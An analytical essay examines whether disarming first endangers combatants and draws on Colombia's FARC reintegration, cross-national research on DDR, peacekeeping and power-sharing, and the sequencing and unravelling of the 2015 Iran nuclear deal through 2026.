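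Some state agents also took part in the violence. In April 2019, a soldier killed Dimar Torres, a former FARC member, in Catatumbo. According to a bulletin from the Fiscalía General de la Nación, the prosecutors' special unit, which also handles attacks on social leaders, includes the security forces among those it investigates. The bulletin does not specify how many of the cases involve former fighters.

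Nobody knows who was responsible in many of the other cases. By the end of 2025, the unit had 728 cases of killings, attempted killings and disappearances involving former fighters or their relatives, and had made progress in 324, according to the Fiscalía General de la Nación's *Boletín operativo*. By June 2026 it had won 109 convictions over attacks on former fighters, only five of them against main instigators. The solved cases may not be typical, because prosecutors may find it easier to identify a well-known armed group than a landowner or officer who hired a gunman.

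The state mainly failed to control other armed groups, and nothing in these figures resembles the government attack feared by the rebels Walter describes. Matching each weapons handover to a government concession would have only partly helped, because the ELN and the Clan del Golfo had promised nothing. The FARC could have insisted on keeping its weapons in each region until police and judges arrived, as Sierra Leone's factions disarmed district by district. That might have saved lives, but the police still have not reached some regions, so the FARC might still be armed there.

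Protection also depends on governments that did not sign the agreement. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office on 7 August 2026, opposes the agreement, though his government has told the UN that it intends to meet its legal obligations. The draft budget for 2027 would cut the reintegration agency's investment funds, which help move people out of danger, by 79.1 percent. Blu Radio's *ONU pide fortalecer la implementación del acuerdo de paz* (2026) reports that six of the eight killings verified between late June and late September happened in August. Six deaths are too few to attribute to the change of government. The UN mission entered 2026 with 200 fewer staff and 17 percent less money, according to the United Nations' *Colombia Must Protect Former Combatants and Speed Rural Reform*.

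### The commanders who went back

On 29 August 2019, Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, appeared in a video with Santrich and other armed commanders and announced a return to war. He accused the state of betraying the agreement and cited the murders of former fighters and social leaders. In a letter that May, he had made the complaint Walter's theory would predict, that it was a serious mistake to hand over the weapons to a state that cheated.

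Márquez had other reasons to leave. Police had arrested Santrich in April 2018 on a US drug-trafficking charge, and Márquez's nephew was helping American investigators. Santrich disappeared in June 2019, shortly after his release. The two men may have feared extradition more than assassination. The FARC's former supreme commander, Rodrigo Londoño, condemned their decision, and most former members stayed with the agreement. Márquez's group, the Segunda Marquetalia, has remained violent. Prosecutors have ordered Márquez's arrest over the killing of the presidential hopeful Miguel Uribe in 2025, according to El Cronista.

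Fear of being murdered explains even less about the dissidents who never disarmed. The First Front, a FARC unit in the southeast, announced in mid-2016 that it would not demobilize, before the agreement had been signed or anyone could have broken it. Its territory was rich in coca, and its commanders had an income to protect. Dissidents have since often killed their former comrades, according to Colombia Peace's *FARC Dissident Groups*, so they have made keeping the agreement more dangerous.

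### Who returns to violence

In November 2026, 10,943 people were still in the reintegration programme, 76 percent of those the government had accredited as FARC members. The other 24 percent include people who died, people who simply left the programme, and people who took up arms again. The Ombudsperson puts the size of this last group in the hundreds. If that means fewer than a thousand, at least 93 percent of former members did not return to war.

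Today's armed groups have mostly recruited people who were not FARC fighters. The UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) says their members are usually young men under 24. A 23-year-old in 2026 was about 14 when the FARC disarmed. The Ombudsperson, Iris Marín, complains that public officials still describe these groups as the same FARC that signed the agreement, which she says puts former fighters in more danger.

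In *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (2018), the political scientists Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio combined a representative survey of nearly 1,500 former members of several armed groups with police records showing who had later returned to crime or to an armed group. Police records miss some offenders, but they are better evidence than asking people whether they have broken the law. The factors most closely associated with relapse included antisocial personality traits, weak family ties, little education and the presence of criminal groups nearby. The last of these fits what happened after the FARC left its territory. The people studied had demobilized before the 2016 agreement, many of them from paramilitary groups or as individual deserters, so the results may not apply fully to guerrillas who left together under a peace deal.

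In another study of Colombia, Sarah Daly, Laura Paler and Cyrus Samii found that former fighters with close ties to their old commanders and comrades were more likely to turn to crime. The same ties can keep people at peace if the commander supports the agreement, as Londoño did. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is extending this work through its project Managing Exits from Armed Conflict. The project surveys people who have left armed groups in Colombia, Nigeria and Iraq, including some who never joined an official programme.

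Ex-combatants who stay out of crime are not necessarily safe. *Measuring ex-combatant reintegration as a peace dividend through the Sustainable Development Goals* found that Colombians who had completed reintegration had more schooling and less unemployment than the average in their municipalities, but were also the group most affected by homicide. Evaluating a programme only by education, jobs and return to crime would therefore miss the largest remaining danger.

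The FARC had wanted its members to settle together, partly so that they could protect one another. About 86 percent now live outside the reintegration areas, often to find work or be near their families. Family ties may help keep them from returning to violence, but ex-combatants scattered across the country are harder for the state to guard.

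## What cross-national studies find about disarmament and lasting peace

The FARC disarmed and did not return to war as an army, but researchers cannot tell from Colombia alone whether disarmament helped keep the peace, because they cannot observe what would have happened after 2017 if the guerrillas had stayed armed. They therefore compare dozens of wars to see whether peace lasted longer where the parties disarmed, shared power or accepted foreign troops.

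These countries are hard to compare because they already differed before disarmament began. Foreign governments may send peacekeepers where they expect violence, while enemies who partly trust each other find it easier to agree to disarm. Suppose 100 wars end in settlements. Half are shaky, with an 80 percent chance of a new war within five years, and half are solid, with a 20 percent chance. Two policies are tried separately. Peacekeepers halve the risk wherever they go, but they go to 40 shaky settlements and only 10 solid ones. A disarmament clause has no effect on the risk, but the parties include one in 40 solid settlements and only 10 shaky ones.

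| Policy | Return to war with it | Return to war without it |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeepers | 34 percent | 32 percent |
| Disarmament clause | 32 percent | 68 percent |

Peacekeepers are useful, and disarmament clauses do not cut the risk of war by more than half, although comparing only the two columns would suggest otherwise.

As with the studies of elections, researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis (2010), in *Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration Programs*, an assessment for a Swedish government agency, also point out that causation may run both ways, since disarmament may help peace and peace makes disarmament possible. There are also few cases to study. A researcher with a hundred settlements may want to account for ten other influences, and each one makes the estimate less precise.

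### Walter's test of guarantees

Walter used the 41 civil wars in her study, which covered 1940 to 1990, to test her proposed remedy, the third-party guarantee. She recorded whether an outside power had promised to protect the parties during the transition, and she classed promises backed by troops who were prepared to fight as the strongest.

*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (Peceny and Stanley 2001), a critique of Barbara Walter's argument about outside guarantees, reports that eight of the seventeen civil war negotiations she studied led to a lasting settlement. It also reports that six of those eight had an outside guarantee, and that the strongest guarantees never failed.

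If we assume for simplicity that none of the failed negotiations had a guarantee, then all six attempts with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without one. If guarantees made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 440 times.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but selection could well explain the result, since guarantees may have gone to the settlements that were most likely to succeed anyway. A government that has to risk its own soldiers will prefer parties who look likely to keep their word. Britain, for example, sent a monitoring force to Rhodesia in 1979 only once all the parties had agreed to a ceasefire.

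A guarantee's strength is also hard to judge until someone tests it. UN troops were in Rwanda in 1994 and in Sierra Leone in 2000 when the peace agreements there collapsed. Walter could fairly answer that neither force had come prepared to fight. But a researcher who already knows how a case ended may be tempted to call every failed guarantee weak, in which case strong guarantees would, by definition, never fail.

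### Central America without an enforcing army

Peceny and Stanley objected that the civil wars in Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala ended even though no outsiders were ready to fight for the settlements. The UN mission in El Salvador had a few hundred military observers, who could not have stopped the army from attacking the FMLN. They credited what they called liberal social reconstruction, in which outsiders and local reformers pressed the former enemies to accept competitive elections, civilian police and respect for human rights. As the parties took up these practices, they argued, each had less reason to fear the other.

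Walter had already found two exceptions herself, so Central America mainly adds to the evidence that forceful guarantees are not strictly necessary. It is less clear how far the lesson applies elsewhere. The three wars ended within a few years of each other, in one region, as the Cold War sponsors of both sides lost interest. Guatemala's guerrillas were too weak by 1996 to threaten the state, so the army had little to gain by destroying them. Some of Nicaragua's demobilized Contras, the rebels the United States had backed, took up arms again in the early 1990s. El Salvador's FMLN disarmed without foreign troops to defend it but kept secret arms caches, so its leaders had apparently not come to trust the army as much as the argument requires.

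### Where peacekeepers go

In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna addressed the selection problem by first studying where peacekeepers go. She found that they tend to go to the harder cases. After adjusting for this, she found that peacekeeping reduced the risk of another war by more than half. In the invented data in the table above, a simple comparison also hides a large benefit from peacekeeping.

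Her adjustment cannot cover everything, but her estimate of the benefit is more likely to be too low than too high, because peacekeepers may also go to places that are dangerous in ways she could not measure. Walter's estimate of the benefit of guarantees is more likely to be too high.

Fortna found little difference between missions with permission to use force and missions that relied on the parties' consent. This partly supports Peceny and Stanley, because it suggests that outsiders do much of their good by monitoring, mediating and making cheaters lose money and reputation. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis also cite Michael Doyle and Sambanis's finding that multidimensional UN operations, which combine soldiers with work such as policing and running elections, substantially raise the chance that peace will last.

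A rebel leader cannot learn from either result how safe he would be on the day he disarms, because the studies measure whether war resumed. A movement can still count as a success even if it never disarms under peacekeepers' observation.

### Sharing power

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied protections within the settlement itself. They distinguished four kinds of power-sharing: political posts, regional autonomy, places in the army and a share of economic resources. They found that settlements combining more of these kinds lasted longer. Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun (2009) distinguished between clauses that reduce fear, such as guaranteed seats in government for a former enemy, and clauses that make returning to war harder, such as the deployment of foreign troops. They found that both kinds helped settlements survive.

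Studies disagree about whether giving rebels places in the army, the form of power-sharing closest to disarmament, helps keep the peace. González Peña (2021), in *Failure of Peace and the Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration (DDR)*, reviews five earlier studies. Hoddie and Hartzell compared 16 peace processes from 1980 to 1996 and found a strong link between merging the armies and keeping the peace. DeRouen and colleagues also found a benefit. Glassmyer and Sambanis examined 138 peace processes from 1945 to 1999 and found no significant effect. They concluded that integration served mostly as an economic strategy and did not give rebels credible security. Two later studies found no effect either.

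The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Hoddie and Hartzell looked at whether the parties had actually merged their forces, which matters because a promise to merge them protects no one until it is carried out.

Another explanation, from Johnson's *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* (2020), is that some power-sharing arrangements expire too soon. If a coalition lasts only until the first election, rebels who expect to lose have little reason to disarm, and the government usually has the advantage at the polls. Permanent constitutional changes, such as reserved seats or a minority veto, reduce what the rebels would lose.

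She tested this on 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015, using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Settlements with constitutional reforms were significantly more likely to end the fighting than those with only transitional arrangements. In her illustrative list of 16 African settlements, all eight constitutional ones succeeded and all eight transitional ones failed.

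There are reasons to doubt such a perfect split. One of the eight successes is Angola's 2002 agreement, which UNITA signed after its defeat, so the government's victory explains that peace at least as well as any constitutional clause. Mozambique counts as a success because the fighting stopped within six months and stayed stopped for five years, although Renamo later took up arms again. Johnson also writes that Angola was carrying out its earlier agreement on schedule when UNITA lost the 1992 election, but both sides were far behind. Her distinction still looks useful, because protection that ends on election day may end just as disarming rebels become unable to protect themselves.

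### What people mean when they say DDR works

Cross-national studies have most often tested whether settlements that include DDR last longer, and their findings conflict. In some studies, completing DDR is associated with lasting peace, but war also interrupts disarmament, so it is hard to tell which caused which. The only substantial cross-national evidence on order and timing concerns elections, which appear safer after the parties have demobilized or received a secure place in the new system. There is almost no cross-national evidence on the order of steps within DDR.

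Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis counted DDR programmes in 51 civil wars that were active between 1979 and 2006, and concluded that no study had yet isolated their effect on peace. Evaluators typically credited a programme with keeping the peace if it had run and war had not resumed. Even employment results were hard to interpret. A World Bank study found that about half of the participants in Sierra Leone had work within roughly a month of discharge, but it gave no figure for former fighters who had stayed out of the programme, so it is unclear whether the programme helped participants find work.

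Disarmament programmes can also do harm. In Haiti in the 1990s, organizers bought weapons that no longer worked, and some sellers used the money to buy better ones. In Liberia, some fighters attacked civilians because they believed foreign donors would give the most to the most feared group. A fair test of these programmes therefore has to allow for a negative effect.

### Do settlements with DDR last longer?

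Muggah (2013), in *Negotiating disarmament and demobilisation*, found disarmament clauses in 22 of 37 comprehensive peace agreements (59 percent). In a wider collection of 640 documents, which included ceasefires and partial accords, only about 10 percent had any DDR provision.

A newer dataset codes each component of DDR separately. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025), in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, report that 47 percent of agreements contain at least one component and 26.9 percent contain all three. A study that codes DDR only as present or absent therefore treats an agreement that just collects rifles the same as one that also provides jobs and army posts. The article uses statistical models to examine what leads parties to include each component, but it does not estimate whether the components make peace last.

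In *Costly Concessions*, Palik (2025) compared the 78 agreements, out of 292, that contained the full DDR package. She coded 12 features, such as how precise the promises were and whether they allowed for coercion. Outsiders had a role in 62 percent of these agreements, and 55 percent set up a national commission to run the process. Only 11 percent mentioned women in armed groups, and 25 percent mentioned minors. The comparison is only descriptive, but it weakens any claim about "the effect of DDR" because even full packages differ so much.

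González Peña tested this more directly. She recorded which parts of DDR each agreement included in 102 peace processes from 1975 to 2012, then used logistic regression to estimate how likely the same government and rebel group were to be at peace two and five years later. She accounted for the length of the war, the presence of other rebel groups, income per person and the age of the political regime.

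| Clause in the agreement | Associated change in the chance of peace |
|---|---|
| Disarmament | Negative, not statistically significant |
| Demobilization | Negative, not statistically significant |
| Rebels join the national army | Up 37 percentage points after two years, 35 after five |
| Rebels return to civilian life | Down 3 points, not statistically significant |
| Both army and civilian reintegration | Up 17 points |

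She suggests that reintegration works through training and psychological care, but those are mostly parts of civilian reintegration, which made no measurable difference in her results. The benefit appeared where rebels could join the army, which leaves some of them armed, paid and close to their old comrades. That fits Walter's account of what people fear when they disarm better than it fits an explanation based on job training. Another possible explanation is that a government that agrees to take former enemies into its army may already have decided to coexist with them.

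The 37 points warrant caution because three of the five earlier studies found no effect from merging armies or from DDR, and because some of her counts are hard to reconcile. She reports that peace had failed in 21 percent of cases after two years and 17 percent after five, but also that at least 30 of the 102 processes failed within the first year.

The raw totals are also inconclusive. Peace followed in 66 percent of the processes with some form of DDR and in 54 percent of those without. But she lists only 26 processes without it. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with DDR to about 34 points higher.

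### Does finishing it help?

A disarmament clause in an agreement may never be carried out, so two recent datasets track the programmes themselves. Kaplan (2024), in *Reintegration Around the World*, identified 149 programmes in 54 countries between 1953 and 2020, nearly three times as many as earlier counts. They cost more than $6 billion and reached over five million people, half of them Chinese soldiers whom Mao's government discharged in the 1950s. Kaplan found formal evaluations for only 49 of the programmes. In 33, organizers delivered help late or not at all, and in 23, armed groups re-recruited significant numbers of people.

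Kaplan's figure of 23 out of 149 can't be read as a 15 percent failure rate, because many entries are missing and, as he notes, nobody has yet compared the figure with re-recruitment where there was no programme. His count also covers far more than post-war settlements, since 67 programmes ran during a war and some dealt only with state soldiers. He calls DDR indispensable to peacebuilding, but his data so far fall well short of supporting that claim.

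Sally Sharif built the DDR-40 dataset to study relapse more closely and introduced it in *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration?* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). It covers 83 programmes between 1980 and 2020, with one entry for each year a programme ran, 407 in all. Each entry includes a score for how far the parties had carried out disarmament, demobilization and reintegration, and records budgets, time in camps and progress on other promises, such as amnesties, prisoner releases and military reform.

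The yearly entries help with the biggest problem in studying completion. Suppose a programme collects 30 percent of a group's weapons and the group then goes back to war. A single score for the whole programme would make incomplete disarmament look like the cause, even if the group had collected its pay, rested its troops and attacked on a date it had chosen in advance. With yearly scores, a researcher can check whether disarmament stalled before the fighting or only afterwards, and whether the government had stopped keeping its own promises in the year before the rebels stopped disarming, as the FMLN said had happened in El Salvador.

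When disarmament stalls before a war, the stall may not have caused the war. UNITA kept its units together in 1992 and then fought, and Savimbi's ambition could explain both. Every case in Sharif's dataset had a DDR programme, so the dataset is much better suited to comparing good programmes with bad ones than to showing whether a programme is better than none.

### The null result from Sierra Leone

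Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein (2007) studied individuals instead of countries. In 2003, after Sierra Leone's factions had disarmed, they surveyed 1,043 former fighters and compared those who had gone through the DDR programme with those who had not. Participants did no better at breaking with their factions, finding work, winning acceptance from their families and neighbours, or coming to support democratic politics. The past behaviour of a fighter's unit mattered more, and people from units that had abused civilians found it hardest to gain acceptance.

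Donors had paid for the programme's training and allowances on the assumption that they would change individual lives. The survey found little sign that they had, which casts serious doubt on the claim that they turned fighters into civilians.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether DDR kept the peace. Suppose 30 percent of former fighters would have rejoined an armed group without a programme, but only 10 percent did with one, because there were fewer guns and no commander was calling people back. Those who skipped the programme would benefit as much as those who joined, so a survey would find 10 percent in both groups and no effect, even though the programme had cut the share who rejoined by two-thirds.

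Fighters who joined the programme and those who stayed away may also have differed from the start. Those who stayed away might have had families and jobs to return to, in which case the programme helped participants catch up. Or they might have been hiding from prosecutors, in which case the comparison makes the programme look more effective than it was. Humphreys and Weinstein could adjust for background and war experience but could not rule out such differences. The comparison is also imprecise. If a survey included 900 people who had joined a programme and 100 who had not, and about nine in ten did well, researchers could easily miss a true difference of five percentage points.

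Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan avoided self-selection in Liberia by randomly choosing which of about 1,100 high-risk men, many of them former fighters, to offer farm training, supplies and counselling. More than a year later, the men who received the offer spent roughly a fifth less time than the others on illegal work such as unlicensed mining, and showed less interest in joining the war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. A well-designed programme can therefore change what former fighters do. But these men had disarmed years earlier, so the experiment could not measure the danger of disarming first.

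### Does the order matter?

Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis described the debate over whether disarmament or jobs should come first as unresolved. Some practitioners want to collect weapons and disband units before spending money on jobs, because villages can't be rebuilt while they are under fire. Others want the jobs first, because people with no other living will keep their guns. Case studies support both sides, and the two researchers doubted that one order is best everywhere.

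In Tajikistan, the government and the opposition ended a civil war in 1997. The opposition handed in only about 36 percent of its personal weapons, and most of its units joined the new security forces intact. Stina Torjesen and Neil MacFarlane argued that postponing disarmament made opposition commanders feel secure and the peace more stable. On their account, a programme that would score badly for disarmament helped to end the war. Kaplan adds that the same approach may have undermined Tajikistan's democratization. Tajikistan is also a single case, and nobody knows whether the peace would have survived a stricter schedule.

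Muggah checked where disarmament first appears in 20 comprehensive agreements and found no clear pattern. It is on the first page of Croatia's 1995 agreement and the last page of Bangladesh's 1997 agreement. These positions are no substitute for data on timing, because a clause at the end of an agreement can still have the earliest deadline.

Larger datasets may not settle the matter, because there have been too few programmes. Suppose that 30 percent of programmes fail when disarmament comes first and 20 percent fail when jobs and army posts come first. That difference would matter a great deal to the people involved, but a researcher would need nearly 600 programmes, split evenly between the two orders and otherwise alike, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Sharif's dataset has 83 programmes and Kaplan's has 149, and organizers did not choose the order at random.

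Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis suggest running experiments within countries. If a programme cannot reach every district at once, its organizers could choose by lottery which ones go first and compare them with those still waiting. Everyone would eventually get the same help. This would work well for training and cash but would be much harder to justify for disarmament, because a district that disarmed early could be defenceless beside neighbours who were still armed.

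## The Iran nuclear deal and what happens when one side withdraws

Too few disarmament programmes exist to determine statistically which order of steps is safest, but a single well-documented case can show how one order worked out. Iran and six major powers carried out the opening steps of their 2015 nuclear deal in the agreed sequence, and inspectors confirmed it. Less than two and a half years later, the United States withdrew and reimposed the sanctions it had lifted.

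Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the European Union as coordinator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked Iran's compliance.

### How long one bomb's worth takes

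American negotiators built the limits around breakout time, which here means the time Iran would need, once it decided to break the limits, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation is:

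breakout time = (work needed for one bomb − work already stored in enriched uranium) / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimated that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). In 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, called IR-1s, each of which could do up to 1 SWU a year. At that rate, starting from natural uranium, they would have needed just under seven months.

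But before the deal, Iran already had more than 16,000 kg of uranium enriched to reactor grade, below 5 percent. Reaching that level takes about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, according to Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. That left about 1,670 SWU for the first bomb, or 2.2 months' work. US Secretary of State John Kerry's figure was "about two months", which FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes and criticizes. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculated 1.6 months.

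The deal changed both parts of the formula. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1s, and it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. By the standard enrichment equations, producing that much gas takes roughly 900 SWU, which leaves 4,100 still to do. The permitted machines would need about 10 months to do the rest at 1 SWU a year each, or 13 months at 0.75, which was nearer the bottom of their recorded range. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* estimated more than a year, and the US government said at least 12 months.

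*The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, put the breakout time at eight months because it also counted about 1,000 better centrifuges, IR-2ms, that Iran had taken down and stored. Each could do 3 to 5 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, so together they might have matched the output of all 5,060 permitted machines. US officials assumed in 2015 that Iran would not reinstall them in a breakout. Iran did so fairly quickly after 2018, so the lower estimate of eight months now looks more realistic.

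Both figures are incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) points out that the one-year estimate covered only the sites Iran had declared, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use a secret site. Iran would also have to build the rest of the weapon. When the talks ended, US intelligence thought this would take about a year, though Iran could do it while enriching uranium.

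### The order of the exchange

An interim deal in November 2013 froze Iran's most worrying nuclear work while the parties negotiated. The full text, in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), then tied the main exchange to a series of named days.

| Date | Iran | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Interim deal, November 2013 | Stops enriching above 5 percent, dilutes or converts its 20 percent uranium, installs no more centrifuges | Release $4.2 billion of frozen oil money in instalments and suspend some sanctions |
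| Adoption Day, October 2015 | Begins the physical work | EU and US prepare the legal orders for relief, which do not yet take effect |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | IAEA confirms the work is complete | UN, EU and US relief takes effect simultaneously |
| Transition Day, October 2023 | Asks parliament to ratify stronger inspections permanently | US president asks Congress to end sanctions permanently, and EU lifts most of the rest |
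| Termination Day, October 2025 | Keeps the limits that last longer | UN Security Council closes the Iran file |

Between Adoption Day and Implementation Day, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 18,000 to 6,104 and put the surplus in storage under IAEA monitoring. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed nuclear material from its underground enrichment site at Fordow, and filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete so that the reactor could not make plutonium for weapons.

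Iran therefore did its physical work before it received most of the sanctions relief. The risk was modest because this stage lasted only three months and Iran's partners had prepared their legal orders in advance. The relief came the same day the IAEA reported. El Salvador's rebels, by contrast, went home before the government had trained enough police or surveyed the land.

The limits were to end in stages too. Iran could begin making a small number of advanced centrifuges after eight years and expand its enrichment capacity after ten. The 300 kg cap on its enriched uranium stockpile, the 3.67 percent cap on enrichment level, and the ban on enrichment at Fordow would last 15 years, until January 2031. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25.

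### What each side could take back

The table gives rough times for undoing each concession. The time for stored centrifuges is the Institute for Science and International Security's assumption about how fast Iran could work after 2022, and the time for replacing uranium comes from the Wisconsin Project.

| Concession | Made by | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Extra access for inspectors | Iran | Immediate |
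| Enriching only to 3.67 percent | Iran | Days |
| Centrifuges in storage | Iran | About a week for each linked group of machines |
| Enriched uranium sent abroad | Iran | At least 2.5 years to make enough reactor-grade uranium for five bombs |
| Reactor core filled with concrete | Iran | Probably years |
| Waivers of US sanctions | United States | One decision, then up to 180 days for companies to leave |
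| Lifting of UN sanctions | UN Security Council | About 65 days |
| Frozen money Iran had already spent | Several states | Impossible |

Iran had given up a lot of enriched uranium, which would take years to replace, but it still had its centrifuges and engineers. The American concession was easier to reverse, because Congress had written many of the sanctions into law and the president had only waived them. He did not have to ask Congress to repeal them until Transition Day, almost eight years after Iran shipped out its uranium.

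The risk that US sanctions would return weakened the relief even before they did. A company deciding whether to build a factory in Iran had to consider what the next US president might do, and most large European banks stayed away. Iran's airlines ordered about 200 planes from Western manufacturers after the deal and received 16 before US sanctions returned. A state that makes concessions in return for lasting trade gains much less if investors doubt that the trade will last.

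### The snapback clause

Western governments worried that Iran might cheat once the sanctions were gone, and that Russia or China would then veto new ones. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Security Council would have to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, instead of voting to restore them. Under this procedure, known as snapback, a participant with a complaint first took it to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board. This took up to 35 days unless everyone agreed to extend it. If the complaint was still unresolved and serious enough, the participant could notify the Security Council.

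The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, whereas a veto normally protects a state from sanctions.

Iran could also file complaints, but the clause was nearly useless to it. If Iran had notified the Council that the United States was breaking the deal, the automatic penalty would have been UN sanctions on Iran. Its only real remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, and Iran stated in the text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do so.

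A matching clause would probably have done little, because the United States can veto UN sanctions against itself, and its own sanctions work largely by shutting foreign companies out of the American market, which no UN resolution could prevent. The negotiators could have set aside money for Iran to collect if sanctions relief ended without a finding that Iran had broken the deal. That would have made withdrawal more expensive for the United States, but Congress would probably have refused to fund it.

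### Withdrawal, and Iran's gradual response

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected to its expiry dates and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and regional allies, but the IAEA had not found Iran in breach of the main nuclear limits. The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November.

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while Europe tried to keep some trade going. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment company, INSTEX, to avoid American banks, but it completed only one transaction. Their governments still supported the deal, but their companies had far more to lose in the United States than they could earn in Iran.

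On 8 May 2019, Iran announced that it would begin reducing its compliance unless the other parties provided economic relief within 60 days. In July it passed the 300 kg stockpile limit and then the 3.67 percent enrichment limit. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, estimated that this would shorten breakout time by about two months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*. Iran dropped its limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and said in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges.

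Iran's approach resembles Osgood's strategy for reducing tension, but in reverse. Iran announced most steps in advance, left time between them for a reply and said it would reverse them if sanctions relief returned. It also kept the inspectors in place. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), breakout in January 2020 would still have taken longer than before the deal.

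Iran's later steps went further. In November 2020, assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and parliament responded with a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, ended the deal's extra monitoring in February and began enriching to 60 percent in April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant. Inspectors estimated its stock of 60 percent uranium at about 18 kg in November 2021, 62 kg a year later and 182 kg in late 2024. By June 2025, the stock had reached 440.9 kg.

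| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | About two months | US secretary of state |
| 2016 to early 2019 | At least 12 months | US government |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The fall was so steep because uranium at 60 percent needs little more enrichment to reach weapons grade. Turning about 42 kg of it into one bomb's worth takes roughly 60 separative work units (SWU) by the standard equations, or about 1 percent of the work needed from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have done that in under five days, once Iran had connected them for the purpose.

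Iran could have diluted the uranium again, but it would still have known how to run advanced centrifuges. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the original limits would therefore have produced a breakout time of less than a year. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* concluded that it would now be months at best. The deal that negotiators tried to revive in 2021 and 2022 was thus worth less to the United States than it had been originally, while Iran wanted a promise that the next president would not also withdraw, which President Biden could not give.

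### Bombs, renewed sanctions and a lost inventory

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its basic inspection agreement, which is separate from the 2015 deal. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA suspended its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, according to a text of its November 2026 report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

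Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August that they were invoking the deal's snapback clause. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists their reasons: Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its enriched uranium. They also had to act before 18 October, when the clause was due to lapse. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. The United States had tried to invoke the clause in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members said it could not, because it had left the deal.

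Snapback worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China could not block it, but it did not restore the inspections. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on procedures for checking the sites, and inspectors then visited some undamaged ones. Iran stopped implementing the agreement after the sanctions returned and formally ended it in November.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June, which Trump and Iran's president signed. *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) reproduces the text as an American official read it to reporters. Under that text, the United States would remove its naval blockade over 30 days, in proportion to the shipping that Iran let through the Strait of Hormuz. American forces would leave the area only after a final deal, which was due within 60 days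 unless both sides extended the deadline. The final deal would also set the schedule for ending sanctions.

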